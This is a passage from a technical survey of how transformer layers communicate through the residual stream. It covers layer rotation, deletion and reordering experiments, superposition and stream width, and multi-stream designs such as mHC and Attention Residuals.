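Information in the stream can survive a change of direction if the change is always the same. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* reports that this is roughly what happens in Oskin's models. From one layer to the next, the directions that stand for concepts turned together by about 29°. A single rotation, which Oskin fitted to ordinary stream vectors and not to the concepts, predicted their new positions with an $R^2$ of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that they hadn't moved. The rotation was also nearly the same for different sets of texts. A later layer could therefore learn to read the information along the turned direction.

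Layers can only add to the stream, so a layer rotates a vector by adding another that cancels part of it and supplies a perpendicular component. To rotate A's write (0, 2, 0, 0) by 29° towards the third coordinate, a layer has to write (0, −0.25, 0.97, 0), which leaves (0, 1.75, 0.97, 0). The first neuron now reads 1.75 from this vector. A neuron that reads along (0, 0.87, 0.48, 0) gets the full 2, but if we split that value by writer, only 1.75 comes from A and the other 0.25 comes from the layer that did the rotation.

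If successive rotations are unrelated to one another, 0.51 of a direction remains after five layers and 0.26 after ten. The virtual weights between distant components would then be small even where the later component depends on what the earlier one wrote.

Over the last layers of these models, where the prediction appears, the best rotation explained only 38% of the change in the stream. Oskin concludes that these layers add the answer as new content instead of rotating older content towards it.

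Work on larger models suggests that one fixed rotation per layer is too simple. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*, calculated the direction in which a small change to the stream most increases a given token's logit, taking all the remaining layers into account. Halfway through OLMo3-7B, this direction was 75° away from the one that the logit lens uses. It also varied so much between texts that no fixed direction for a token could have an average cosine above 0.35 with the calculated directions. In SmolLM3-3B the limit was 0.30.

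These results rule out a fixed dictionary that maps each direction to its effect on the output. They are weaker evidence against the claim that later components can read earlier writes. A component's read matrix is the same for every text, but what follows the read depends on attention patterns and on which neurons are active. A message's effect on the final prediction would therefore vary with the text even if the message's direction stayed the same.

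Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured how small changes at the bottom of a network affect the top. In Llama 3.1 8B, the response was concentrated in about seven of 4,096 directions. In OLMo 3 7B, the number was about 42, down from 326 before training, so training creates most of the bottleneck. These are effective counts, which a few strongly amplified directions can lower even when changes in other directions still reach the top. Information that layer 3 writes for layer 9 also doesn't need to reach the last layer.

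Information from an early layer can therefore still affect a late one after rotation, but it takes a different route. If the layers in between keep re-encoding the information, the late component reads mostly what they wrote. Function composition describes such a chain quite well. The channel description adds that a component can read an earlier component's output directly, which fits best when the two are close together or the layers between them leave the direction unchanged.

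## What happens when layers are removed, swapped or run side by side?

A trained transformer usually keeps working when one of its middle layers is removed, and often when several of them run in the wrong order or in parallel. There would be no reason to expect this if the layers formed a simple chain, because layer 8 might produce its result in a form that only layer 9 could use. The residual stream is instead a sum, which seems safer because deleting a layer directly removes only one of dozens of terms, although later layers compute their own terms from the stream, so those can change as well.

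*What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the whole effect. Let $g_\ell$ be the write of layer $\ell$, and let $J_j$ be the Jacobian of a later layer $j$, the matrix that describes how that layer's write responds to a small change in the stream. Deleting layer $\ell$ then removes roughly

$$(I+J_L)\cdots(I+J_{\ell+2})(I+J_{\ell+1})\,g_\ell$$

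from the final stream. If no later layer responded, every $J_j$ would be zero and the network would lose only $g_\ell$. Unless later layers compensate, a missing layer therefore does least harm when nothing after it uses what it wrote.

### What each experiment takes away

Suppose two neighbouring layers would write $g_1(h)$ and $g_2(h)$ if each read the same stream $h$. The second layer actually reads $h + g_1(h)$, which changes its write by

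$$\delta_{12} = g_2\big(h+g_1(h)\big) - g_2(h).$$

*Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) uses this quantity to measure how much one layer's write affects the next layer's computation. The quantity also shows how the usual experiments differ. In the table, $\delta_{21}$ is the change in the first layer's write when that layer reads the second layer's write.

| Experiment | What the two layers add to $h$ | Difference from normal |
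| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal order | $g_1(h)+g_2(h)+\delta_{12}$ | None |
| Delete the first layer | $g_2(h)$ | Loses $g_1(h)$ and $\delta_{12}$ |
| Run both side by side on $h$ | $g_1(h)+g_2(h)$ | Loses $\delta_{12}$ |
| Swap the layers | $g_1(h)+g_2(h)+\delta_{21}$ | Has $\delta_{21}$ in place of $\delta_{12}$ |

Running two layers side by side is the cleanest test of whether they communicate, because both still write to the stream and only the second layer's response to the first is removed. Swapping them is less conclusive, because it can have no effect even when the later layer responds to the earlier one. For example, if each layer adds 10% of whatever it reads, the stream grows by a factor of 1.21 in either order, but by a factor of 1.20 when the layers run side by side.

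A network's tolerance of such changes is evidence that layers' writes to the residual stream add up, but not that layers communicate through it. If two layers can run side by side without hurting performance, the second layer makes no important use of what the first one wrote, which is evidence against communication between those two layers. A pair that can't run side by side without hurting performance would be better evidence for a channel.

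### Deletion and reordering

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single layers from trained image classifiers. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer VGG, a network without shortcuts, reduced its accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, accuracy changed noticeably only when they deleted a block that reduces the image's resolution. Removing ten blocks left an error of around 20%, and the error rose gradually as they reordered more blocks.

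Veit and colleagues expanded the 54-block network into $2^{54}$ paths. Removing one block eliminates half of them. The researchers compared the paths to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, but the comparison is loose because all the paths share the same blocks.

Language models behave similarly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that deleting any layer except the first hardly raised perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models generally kept 72–95% of the original accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers of a Pythia model. In the middle layers,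 swapping did less harm than deleting, as expected from the table, because a swap keeps both layers' own writes.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) altered longer stretches of the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. Running the middle layers in random order did less harm than reversing them, and both did less harm than leaving them out. Replacing all the middle layers with copies of the central one did the most harm. Sun and colleagues concluded that the middle layers do different things but use a shared set of coordinates.

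In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) compared swapping two layers with copying one layer's weights over the other's. In every pair tested, the swap changed the model's predictions no more than the copy did, and in Pythia the gap between the two tests grew during training. Many layers therefore seem fairly easy to move, even though they are hard to replace with a copy of another layer.

One explanation is that the layers average out one another's errors. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted the losses of about 200 language models and found that the depth-dependent part falls roughly as $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Averaging would produce this, because if $L$ layers estimate the same thing with independent errors, the error of their average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{L}$ and the loss shrinks as the square of that, $1/L$.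 Copies of a single layer would all make the same error, which may be why Sun's repeated layer did so badly.

Layers that average in this way don't need to read one another. However, Liu and colleagues can't exclude other mechanisms that give the same curve. They also point out that layers could form groups with different functions, averaging within each group and communicating between groups. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) attributes the ensemble-like behaviour to the nonlinearity of attention.

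### Running layers side by side

In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) ran layers of Llama 2 7B on the same input and added up their writes. The model has 496 pairs of layers, each with a direct link from the earlier layer to the later one. The table shows how many of these links each change removes.

| Change to Llama 2 7B | Steps in sequence | Links removed | Perplexity |
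| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Ten layers, starting at layer 17, all side by side | 23 | 45 | 9.3 |
| Layers 4 to 29 side by side in pairs | 19 | 13 | 9.1 |

Removing 45 links among later layers did about as much damage as removing 13 links between neighbouring layers across most of the network. This suggests the later layers use one another's output less.

Running layers in pairs raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1. This adds 0.38 nats to the loss, which makes the correct token about a third less likely on average. Calvo González and colleagues describe the damage as minor, but the increase in loss is four times that from freezing the five induction heads in GPT-2 small on ordinary text. The experiment leaves 483 of the 496 links between layers in place, including every link between layers that are not neighbours. In Wang's map of GPT-2 small, outstanding links between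 heads were rarer between neighbouring layers than between layers eight apart, so pairing neighbours may leave most of the communication intact. Running layers in groups of three, which also cuts links between layers two apart, worked less well.

For practical use, Calvo González and colleagues let both MLPs in a pair of layers read both attention outputs, which restores part of the lost communication. With 14 layers paired this way, accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, was 45.3%, compared with 45.8% for the original model. It fell to 40.8% with 16 layers and 35.2% with 18. On PIQA, which tests reasoning about everyday physical situations, pairing 18 layers lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Some links between layers 10 and 14 therefore matter a great deal for exam questions but very little for PIQA.

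Sun and colleagues also ran middle layers side by side, but they averaged the results instead of adding the writes. Performance declined gradually on everything except GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. Feeding the average back through the same layers several more times improved performance, and the best number of passes was roughly proportional to the number of layers. They had expected this improvement if some layers contribute only after others have written to the stream, which would be a form of communication. However, averaging ten layers also shrinks each write to a tenth of its size, and ten passes would restore it, so the size of the writes could explain the result without any communication.

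Engineers already use this tolerance to save time. *CQIL* (2024) runs later layers concurrently on an earlier layer's input, and reports that the inputs of different layers are more alike in larger models. *Cannot Wait to Verify* (2026) drafts tokens by running several layers at once on a shared state, then verifies the drafts, so the layers don't have to be truly independent.

### How much later layers respond

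Instead of measuring only the damage to the output, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's write changed. If $w_\ell$ is the normal write of a later layer and $\bar w_\ell$ its write after the skip, the effect is

$$\frac{\lVert w_\ell-\bar w_\ell\rVert}{\lVert w_\ell\rVert}.$$

They took the largest value over all token positions in ten GSM8K problems, so that a link would show up even if the model rarely used it. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers' writes considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet the second-half layers were just as important for the prediction at the current token. This is consistent with each late layer adding its own adjustment to the logits, with little communication between layers.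 Skipping second-half layers made almost no difference to predictions for later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

These measurements probably understate how well late layers could read one another's outputs, because the growth of the stream also weakens the effect of late writes.

Csordás and colleagues also used a version of path patching for whole layers, removing a layer's write from the input of one later layer at a time without letting the change spread. The strong effects were concentrated in a few pairs of layers, which were not always close together. Some of these links ran from earlier tokens to later ones, as those of an induction head do. Layers in a model of this size therefore do communicate directly.

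Most other models show the same division into halves. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found it in Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. These models did not use noticeably more of their layers when trained on long chains of reasoning or given harder problems. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports weak late layers in protein models of up to 15 billion parameters, and some of these models also had a weak region among the early layers. Csordás and colleagues found one exception, Qwen 3 32B. Its early layers made little use of one another's results from earlier tokens until about layer 40, where a single layer gathered most of that information.

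### A stronger response between neighbours

Kim and Lim's results give less support to the idea that layers are independent. In seven trained models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, $\delta_{12}$ was on average 52–80% as long as the second layer's actual write. The second layer would therefore have written something quite different without the first.

Part of this response can be explained without messages. In the Pythia models, the figure was already 30–43% with random weights, before any layer had adapted to another. Training then multiplied it by 1.6 to 1.8. Some of that increase may come from the leaking gates described in the previous section.

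To test whether the response is useful, Kim and Lim subtracted $\delta_{12}$ from the stream after the second layer, which is the same as running the two layers side by side. This multiplied perplexity by 2.3 to 218, depending on the model, whereas subtracting a random vector of the same length multiplied it by 1.2 to 18.6. The response therefore contains something that later layers depend on. Surprisingly, altering one pair raised perplexity much more here than altering 13 pairs did in Llama 2 7B, where it rose by a factor of about 1.5. This is probably because Kim and Lim's pairs cover the whole network, including the first layers, which Calvo González and colleagues left unchanged.

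The same method can isolate an effect that appears only when three or more layers are all present. For three layers, the effect is the result of running all three, minus the results of running each pair, plus the results of running each layer alone, minus the input. Before training, the effect that required six neighbouring layers was 2–7% as long as the last layer's write. After training, it was 37–140% as long. It can exceed 100% because the formula adds and subtracts large vectors. Function composition best describes a computation that needs six layers in succession, and training clearly produces such computations. In Pythia-1.4B, they began to strengthen only after about two billion tokens.

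### Where order matters

Garcia copied layers' weights over their neighbours' in GPT-2 Medium and measured the change in the model's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The change was less than 0.10 nats for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs, but 2.60 nats for the first two layers. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. Every later layer has trained on a residual stream that contains the first layer's output.

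Models also depend heavily on the layers soon after the first. Kim and Lim removed groups of four neighbouring layers from Pythia-6.9B, which has a perplexity of 19.3 when intact. Removing the group with the weakest joint effect, layers 22 to 25, raised perplexity to 39.7, while removing the group with the strongest, layers 3 to 6, raised it to 8,146.

A layer can also be indispensable without strong dependence between it and its neighbour. In Pythia-1B, the two neighbouring layers that depended least on each other were layers 1 and 2. Removing them raised perplexity from 30 to 233, while removing the most dependent pair raised it to 91. Layers 1 and 2 evidently contribute something important on their own.

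The effect of reordering the last layers varies by model. Swapping the last two severely harmed Pythia models, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Shuffling the last two layers of Llama 2 7B also raised its perplexity significantly, although the layers just before them were among the least sensitive to reordering.

### What average loss can hide

If removing a link between layers raises the loss by 3 nats on one token in a hundred and leaves the other tokens unaffected, the average loss rises by only 0.03 nats. The link may still be essential for a particular task.

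In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted single layers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Deleting some layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and a programming test but left the quality of news summaries about the same. The positions of these sensitive layers differed between models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, deleting layer 23 caused many mismatched parentheses in code.

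Small errors can accumulate over a long answer, so Shrestha and colleagues also tested 200 short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, scoring only the first token of the answer. Deleting layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B still reduced accuracy substantially, which means those layers had contributed to the arithmetic itself.

Removing a quarter of Llama's layers cut its score on GSM8K from 79.3% to 0.9%. Retraining the pruned model on the original model's solutions raised the score to 51.5% at best. On multiple-choice benchmarks, a similar but more general form of retraining restored about 90% of the original performance. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that pruned models often can't produce an answer they can still pick from a list. Multiple-choice tests therefore make layers look more dispensable than they are.

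### Small writes and compensation

A network can tolerate the deletion of a layer simply because each layer changes little. A plain chain would tolerate it too if each function returned nearly what it received and the later functions weren't too sensitive. The contrast between VGG and the ResNet is therefore compatible with the function-composition description. It shows that the ResNet's layers learned to make changes that the rest of the network could do without. Shortcuts make this easier to learn.

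The writes in language models aren't always small. In Pythia-410m, Liu and colleagues found that a typical middle layer turns the stream vector by about 26°. A write perpendicular to the stream must be nearly half as long as the stream vector to turn it that far. The angle is smaller in models with more layers, which helps explain why they tolerate the loss of a layer better.

Later components can also make up for a missing one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was disabled, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for single heads by comparing a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit when the head's output was replaced with its output on another text. Many heads in later layers showed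 some self-repair, but it was rarely complete.

Some of this is not repair in the usual sense. When later heads erase an earlier head's write, as in the previous section, removing the earlier head looks like self-repair because the later heads no longer have that write to cancel. Normalisation can have a similar effect, because removing a large write scales up everything that remains.

Removing a head may hardly change the output even when a later head is closely connected to it, because the later head can compensate. If the later head changes its write when the earlier one is missing, it must have been responding to the earlier write or to something that depended on it. Csordás's measurements of the later writes themselves are therefore better evidence of independence than a small rise in loss.

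## Is the stream too narrow, and what happens when the plain sum is replaced?

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than neurons writing to it, yet widening it improves language models only modestly. The argument that it is too narrow starts from the count given at the beginning. Each layer has four neurons per stream dimension, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has. A wider model has the same ratio, because its MLP blocks grow along with its stream. The ratio changes only with depth. At the halfway point it is twice the number of layers, which gives 24 for GPT-2 small and 96 for the largest GPT-2.

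The count gives an upper limit on the demand for space. Actual demand may be lower, since several neurons may respond to the same thing and write along the same direction, and a neuron that barely activates on most texts takes up little space. Whether 100 writers per dimension is too many depends on how many different messages the stream carries at once.

### Superposition

The usual explanation of how a network fits more messages than dimensions is superposition, which means giving features directions that are nearly perpendicular. A feature here is anything the network keeps track of, such as whether the text is in French. Only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in $d$ dimensions, but many more can come close. For two random directions, the chance that their cosine exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Since $N$ directions form about $N^2/2$ pairs,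 a set in which no pair exceeds $\varepsilon$ must exist as long as

$$N < e^{\,d\varepsilon^2/4}.$$

GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions are guaranteed to fit about 2,000 directions if the cosine between any two may not exceed 0.2, and 32 million if the limit is 0.3. With 7,168 dimensions, 60 million directions fit even at a limit of 0.1.

Superposition causes interference, which limits how many features can be active together. In the earlier calculation for random directions in GPT-2 small, a few dozen equally strong writes were enough to make a simple reader unreliable. The stream can easily hold a million features if only twenty are active on any one token, but not a thousand that are all active on every token. Superposition therefore answers the bandwidth argument only if most features are rarely active. Even then it has side effects, such as the harmful weight from "IN" to "utions" in the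 small model that Turner and colleagues studied.

### Why a few large directions don't mean few channels

A few directions often account for most of the variance in a stream, but the model may still be using many others. Variance adds up squared sizes, while a component depends on what lies along its own read direction. Suppose that 10 of 768 perpendicular directions vary independently with a standard deviation of 30 and the other 758 with a standard deviation of 1. The ten large directions account for 92% of the variance, yet a neuron that reads along one of the small ones still receives its message without interference. Normalisation shrinks the message by a factor of about 3.6, and larger read weights can make up for that.

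The number of dominant directions also depends on the optimiser. In *ResBM*, Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026) compared the matrices MLP blocks use to write to the stream in models trained with AdamW and with Muon. With AdamW, a few directions were much stronger than the rest, while with Muon many more directions were substantial. The models had the same task, so the number of dominant directions can't depend only on how many messages the task needs.

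ResBM compresses the stream when different machines hold different layers and exchange it over a slow connection. At each transfer between machines, a small encoder reduces each token's vector to 1/128 of its size, and a decoder on the next machine expands it again. Both train with the rest of the model. Aboudib and colleagues report that the compressed models learn about as fast as uncompressed ones trained with AdamW.

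If a stream has 4,096 dimensions, everything that later layers receive about a token has to fit into 32 numbers at the boundary. This seriously challenges the idea that models need all of the stream's width, but it doesn't show that 32 channels would be enough throughout. The decoder is nonlinear, so it can separate messages that no linear read could. The stream also has its full width between boundaries, where the layers may exchange much more than they send across them.

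### Several streams side by side

In an ordinary transformer, nobody can widen the stream without enlarging every read and write matrix too. Hyper-Connections, which Defa Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, allow this by keeping $n$ streams, usually four. If $X_\ell$ is the matrix whose $n$ rows are the streams before sublayer $\ell$, the update is

$$X_{\ell+1} = H^{\text{res}}_\ell X_\ell + \big(H^{\text{post}}_\ell\big)^{\top} F_\ell\big(H^{\text{pre}}_\ell X_\ell\big).$$

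The $n$ weights in $H^{\text{pre}}_\ell$ combine the streams into one vector of ordinary width, which the sublayer $F_\ell$ reads. The $n$ weights in $H^{\text{post}}_\ell$ set how much of the sublayer's output is added to each stream, and the $n \times n$ matrix $H^{\text{res}}_\ell$ mixes the streams. All three have a fixed part and a part that depends on the token. With one stream and all weights equal to 1, this is the plain sum. Using four streams reduces the 100 neurons per dimension in the 50-layer example to 25.

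In the earlier four-dimensional example, interference from B raised the first neuron's input from 2 to 2.5. If A and B write to different streams, a layer that reads only A's stream avoids this interference. But the read weights apply to the whole layer, so if one neuron needs A and another in the same block needs B, the layer has to read both streams, and the first neuron's input may be 2.5 again.

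The original design becomes unstable in large models because the mixing matrices multiply from layer to layer. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, measured amplification of up to about 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters, whose loss suddenly rose after about 12,000 training steps. Their solution, manifold-constrained Hyper-Connections or mHC, requires the entries of every mixing matrix to be non-negative and each row and column to add up to 1. This reduced the maximum amplification to about 1.6. (It isn't exactly 1 because the method only approximates the constraint, by rescaling rows and columns 20 times in turn.)

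The constraint also preserves part of the channel description. Because each column of the mixing matrix adds up to 1, mixing doesn't change the total of the streams. With $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones and $c_\ell$ for the sum of the write weights,

$$\mathbf 1^{\top}X_{\ell+1} = \mathbf 1^{\top}X_\ell + c_\ell\,F_\ell\big(H^{\text{pre}}_\ell X_\ell\big).$$

The total therefore behaves like an ordinary residual stream, where a write remains until another write cancels it. Mixing can erase only the differences between streams. If every entry of the matrix is 1/4, all four streams become copies of their average, and any benefit of keeping A and B separate is lost.

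In the 27-billion-parameter model, mHC lowered the loss by 0.021 compared with a plain stream and raised the score on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, from 43.8% to 51.0%. Training took 6.7% longer. DeepSeek later used mHC in models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Those models also use a new attention design and the Muon optimizer, so their performance doesn't show how much mHC contributed.

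### A test with a known message

Image generators offer a clearer test, because the amount of information that must pass through the stream depends on what the network predicts. Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, studied transformers that learn to turn noise into images. In training, the network receives a mixture of a clean image $x$ and noise $\epsilon$:

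$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\epsilon .$$

It can predict either the clean image or the velocity $v = x - \epsilon$, the direction from noise to image. Each prediction can be computed from the other, since

$$v = \frac{x - x_t}{1-t}.$$

A network that predicts velocity has to carry the noise through the stream from the first layer to the last, because its output has to reproduce the noisy input $x_t$. If it predicts the clean image instead, it can discard the noise, because the formula that converts its prediction to a velocity adds $x_t$ back in.

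The network works on patches of 16 × 16 pixels, or 768 numbers each. Eight directions account for 90% of the variance in clean patches, but it takes 668 to account for the same share of the variance in the velocity. Variance is a reasonable measure of demand on the stream here because the training loss is a squared error on the predicted numbers, so directions with little variance hardly affect it.

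The table gives the FID (Fréchet inception distance), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The four-stream networks use mHC and have almost the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation as the others. DINOv2 is an image-recognition network whose internal features can replace pixels.

| Data | Prediction | One stream | Four streams |
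| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels | Clean image | 10.19 | 9.78 |
| Pixels | Velocity | 139.83 | 25.36 |
| DINOv2 features | Clean features | 5.50 | 3.93 |
| DINOv2 features | Velocity | 16.56 | 3.98 |

The extra streams helped most where the network had to carry the noise. Liang and colleagues also found that a single direct connection from the input to the output, scaled by one learned number, reduced the FID for velocity to 9.99 without extra streams. The connection gave the noise another route, so the narrow stream was no longer a problem. They then applied a lossless transformation to the pixels that made clean patches vary equally in all 768 directions. This raised the FID for clean images from 10.19 to 132.95, as expected if performance depends on how many directions the stream must carry.

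Keeping the streams apart also helped. Giving each of the four streams its own quarter of the patch lowered the FID for velocity from 25.36 to 13.25. Removing the mixing between streams and making the read and write weights the same for every token lowered it further, to 11.50.

This is the best evidence that a stream can be too narrow, because the message, its source and its destination are all known. Language models may not need to carry anything comparable, since predicting the next token doesn't generally require a network to reproduce its whole input. We therefore can't use the large effect for velocity to estimate how much room a language model lacks.

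### How trained language models use four streams

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, 43 layers and four streams. They measured how evenly each sublayer spreads its read or write weights over the streams. If $p_j$ is the share of the weight on stream $j$, the effective number of streams is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}.$$

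Equal shares across the four streams give 4, and putting the whole share on one stream gives 1. Shares of 70%, 20%, 10% and 0% give about 1.9. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 2.0 for reads and 1.8 for writes.

The preferred streams changed with depth. Two of them were the main source for 32 of the 44 sublayers in the first half of the model, and the other two for 36 of the 42 in the second half. The streams also held different vectors, with an average cosine of 0.40 after the first layer. Thirty-eight percent of sublayers read mainly from one stream and wrote mainly to another. One would expect this if some writes were meant for later layers, though it doesn't show which layers use them.

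Zhao and colleagues then altered the finished model without retraining it:

| Change to DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Rise in perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| No mixing between streams in layers 22–42 | 1.9% |
| No mixing between streams in layers 0–21 | 41.4% |
| Mixing in layers 0–21 fixed at its average for each sublayer | 0.2% |
| Only the three largest read weights kept | 2.4% |
| Only the three largest write weights kept | 2.7% |
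| Only the two largest read weights kept | 12.1% |
| Only the two largest write weights kept | 14.0% |

The early mixing matters, but it hardly needs to depend on the text. The late layers barely mixed the streams to begin with, so removing that mixing did little damage. These layers may still use the extra room, since a stream that passes between layers unmixed is well suited to storing information.

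The model also relies on more than its average of two effective streams. Keeping only the two largest write weights reduced accuracy on GSM8K maths problems from 95.8% to 58.2%, so multi-step arithmetic evidently depends on the small weights too.

Smaller models make less use of the extra room. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov trained four-stream models for *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026). Zhao and colleagues give the models' sizes as 120 and 360 million parameters. The layers read mostly from one stream and wrote mostly to that same stream, which also held most of the features found by a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns a shared dictionary for several vectors.

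The streams begin as identical copies with no assigned roles. Alimaskina and colleagues suggest that a small early advantage then reinforces itself: a stream that receives more writes grows larger, so it contributes more to later reads. To test this, they made the copies slightly different by giving each its own learned scaling at the start. The streams became more even in size, and perplexity fell from 24.6 to 22.8 in the larger mHC model, but only from 26.4 to 26.1 in the smaller one. Unused streams are therefore weak evidence that a model has enough room, because training may have failed to make use of them.

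### Letting each layer weight earlier outputs

Attention Residuals, a design by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replaces the fixed sum altogether. The team's motivation is close to the objection about summation discussed earlier. In an ordinary network, *Attention Residuals* (2026) argues, a layer receives only "a single compressed state that conflates all earlier layer outputs". In the new design, each sublayer gets its own weighted average of those outputs:

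$$h_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1}\alpha_{i\to\ell}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i\to\ell} = \frac{\exp\big(q_\ell\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1}\exp\big(q_\ell\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)} .$$

Here $v_0$ is the embedding, $v_i$ is the output of sublayer $i$, and $q_\ell$ is a learned query vector for the sublayer that reads. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The query is the same for every text, but the weights depend on the outputs it is compared with. All queries start at zero, so training begins with equal weights.

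Suppose a layer in the four-dimensional example multiplies A's output, (0, 2, 0, 0), by 0.8 and multiplies the embedding and B's output, (0, 0.5, 1, 0), by 0.1 each. The layer then receives the weighted sum (0.1, 1.65, 0.1, 0). The first neuron gets 1.6 from A and 0.05 from B, so A's contribution is 32 times B's, up from four times with the plain sum.

Storing every output is expensive when a model is spread over many machines. The block version therefore adds up the outputs within a group of consecutive sublayers, as in an ordinary stream, and applies separate weights only to the groups' totals and the embedding. The Kimi Team compared several designs in a 16-layer model, which has 32 sublayers:

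| What a sublayer receives | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Plain sum | 1.766 |
| Last eight outputs and the embedding, weighted | 1.764 |
| Embedding and one total of all other outputs, weighted | 1.757 |
| Totals of four sublayers each, weighted | 1.746 |
| All outputs, with weights that don't depend on the text | 1.749 |
| All outputs, with weights that depend on the text | 1.737 |
| Four streams with mHC | 1.747 |

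A network whose layers could access only the embedding and the outputs of the last eight sublayers did as well as one that used the plain sum. The layers in between can therefore pass on whatever the plain sum would have delivered directly. But access to all the outputs lowered the loss much further, which suggests that old outputs are useful when a layer can select them individually. Separating only the embedding from everything else gave nearly a third of the full improvement.

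The learned weights were largest on the output of the sublayer just before, and the embedding received some weight at all depths. Attention sublayers drew on older outputs more than MLPs did. These weights show more directly than virtual weights in an ordinary model which outputs a layer draws on, but they don't show which part of an output the layer uses.

The Kimi Team estimated from runs with five model sizes that the block version reaches the same loss as a plain stream trained with 1.25 times as much computation. With the same computation, the block version's loss in that comparison was 0.022 lower, about the same as DeepSeek's gain from mHC. A block model with 48 billion parameters scored 44.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 36.9% for the plain version. The gain on MMLU was smaller, from 73.5% to 74.6%.

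The design has since gone into Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 uses computation about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but this figure reflects the combined effect of all the changes to the model and its training. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), K3 has 93 layers in eight blocks, so a sublayer selects from at most nine vectors. Each complete block sums the outputs of about 23 sublayers, so within a block K3 has much the same summation problem as any other transformer.

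Luo, Cai and Hu's *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that a reimplementation of Attention Residuals did worse than the plain sum, with a perplexity of 18.6 against 17.4 in a model with 7.6 billion parameters. However, the reimplementation selects among running totals, which are nearly the same from one layer to the next, whereas the Kimi Team's equations use the layers' separate outputs. When Luo and colleagues kept the ordinary stream and added a weighted selection of the changes made by groups of layers, perplexity fell to 16.0. This suggests that selecting among the changes layers make is more useful than selecting among the running totals, although the runs were short, at 10,000 steps, and the two versions also differ in other ways.

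### What survives of the channel description

A layer's input is a weighted sum of earlier writes in all these designs:

$$h_\ell = \sum_{i<\ell} M_{i\to\ell}\,v_i .$$

In a plain stream, every $M_{i\to\ell}$ is 1. In Hyper-Connections, it is a number determined by the write weights of sublayer $i$, the mixing in between, and the read weights of sublayer $\ell$. In Attention Residuals, it is $\alpha_{i\to\ell}$. A DenseNet goes further and gives each earlier output its own read matrix.

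The sum is still linear, so a component's input still splits exactly into one contribution per writer if the weights $M_{i\to\ell}$ are held at their recorded values. Low-dimensional messages and interference also remain possible, because each layer still reads one combined vector.

There is a larger change to the claim that a write persists until a component deletes it. In the full version of Attention Residuals, a layer can ignore an old output without removing it, and a later layer can still give that output a large weight. The output stays available at its original size, so it doesn't fade as a write in an ordinary stream does when later writes increase the stream's norm. Layers therefore have little need to delete old outputs, except within blocks.

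Later layers can now literally read particular earlier outputs, at least those of whole sublayers or blocks, because the network stores these outputs separately and calculates a weight for each one. It doesn't do this for individual heads or neurons. All the heads in a layer receive the same weighted average, and their writes are added together before any later layer can choose among them. The Kimi Team also tried letting 16 groups of coordinates choose their sources separately, but this raised the loss of the block version from 1.746 to 1.752. They conclude that each output is useful or not as a whole. This conclusion seems too strong, because messages need not line up with fixed groups of coordinates.

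Tools made for a single stream need some changes:

- **The logit lens** needs a rule for combining several streams or stored outputs into one vector before it can decode them. Direct logit attribution has to multiply each write by its weight in the final read.
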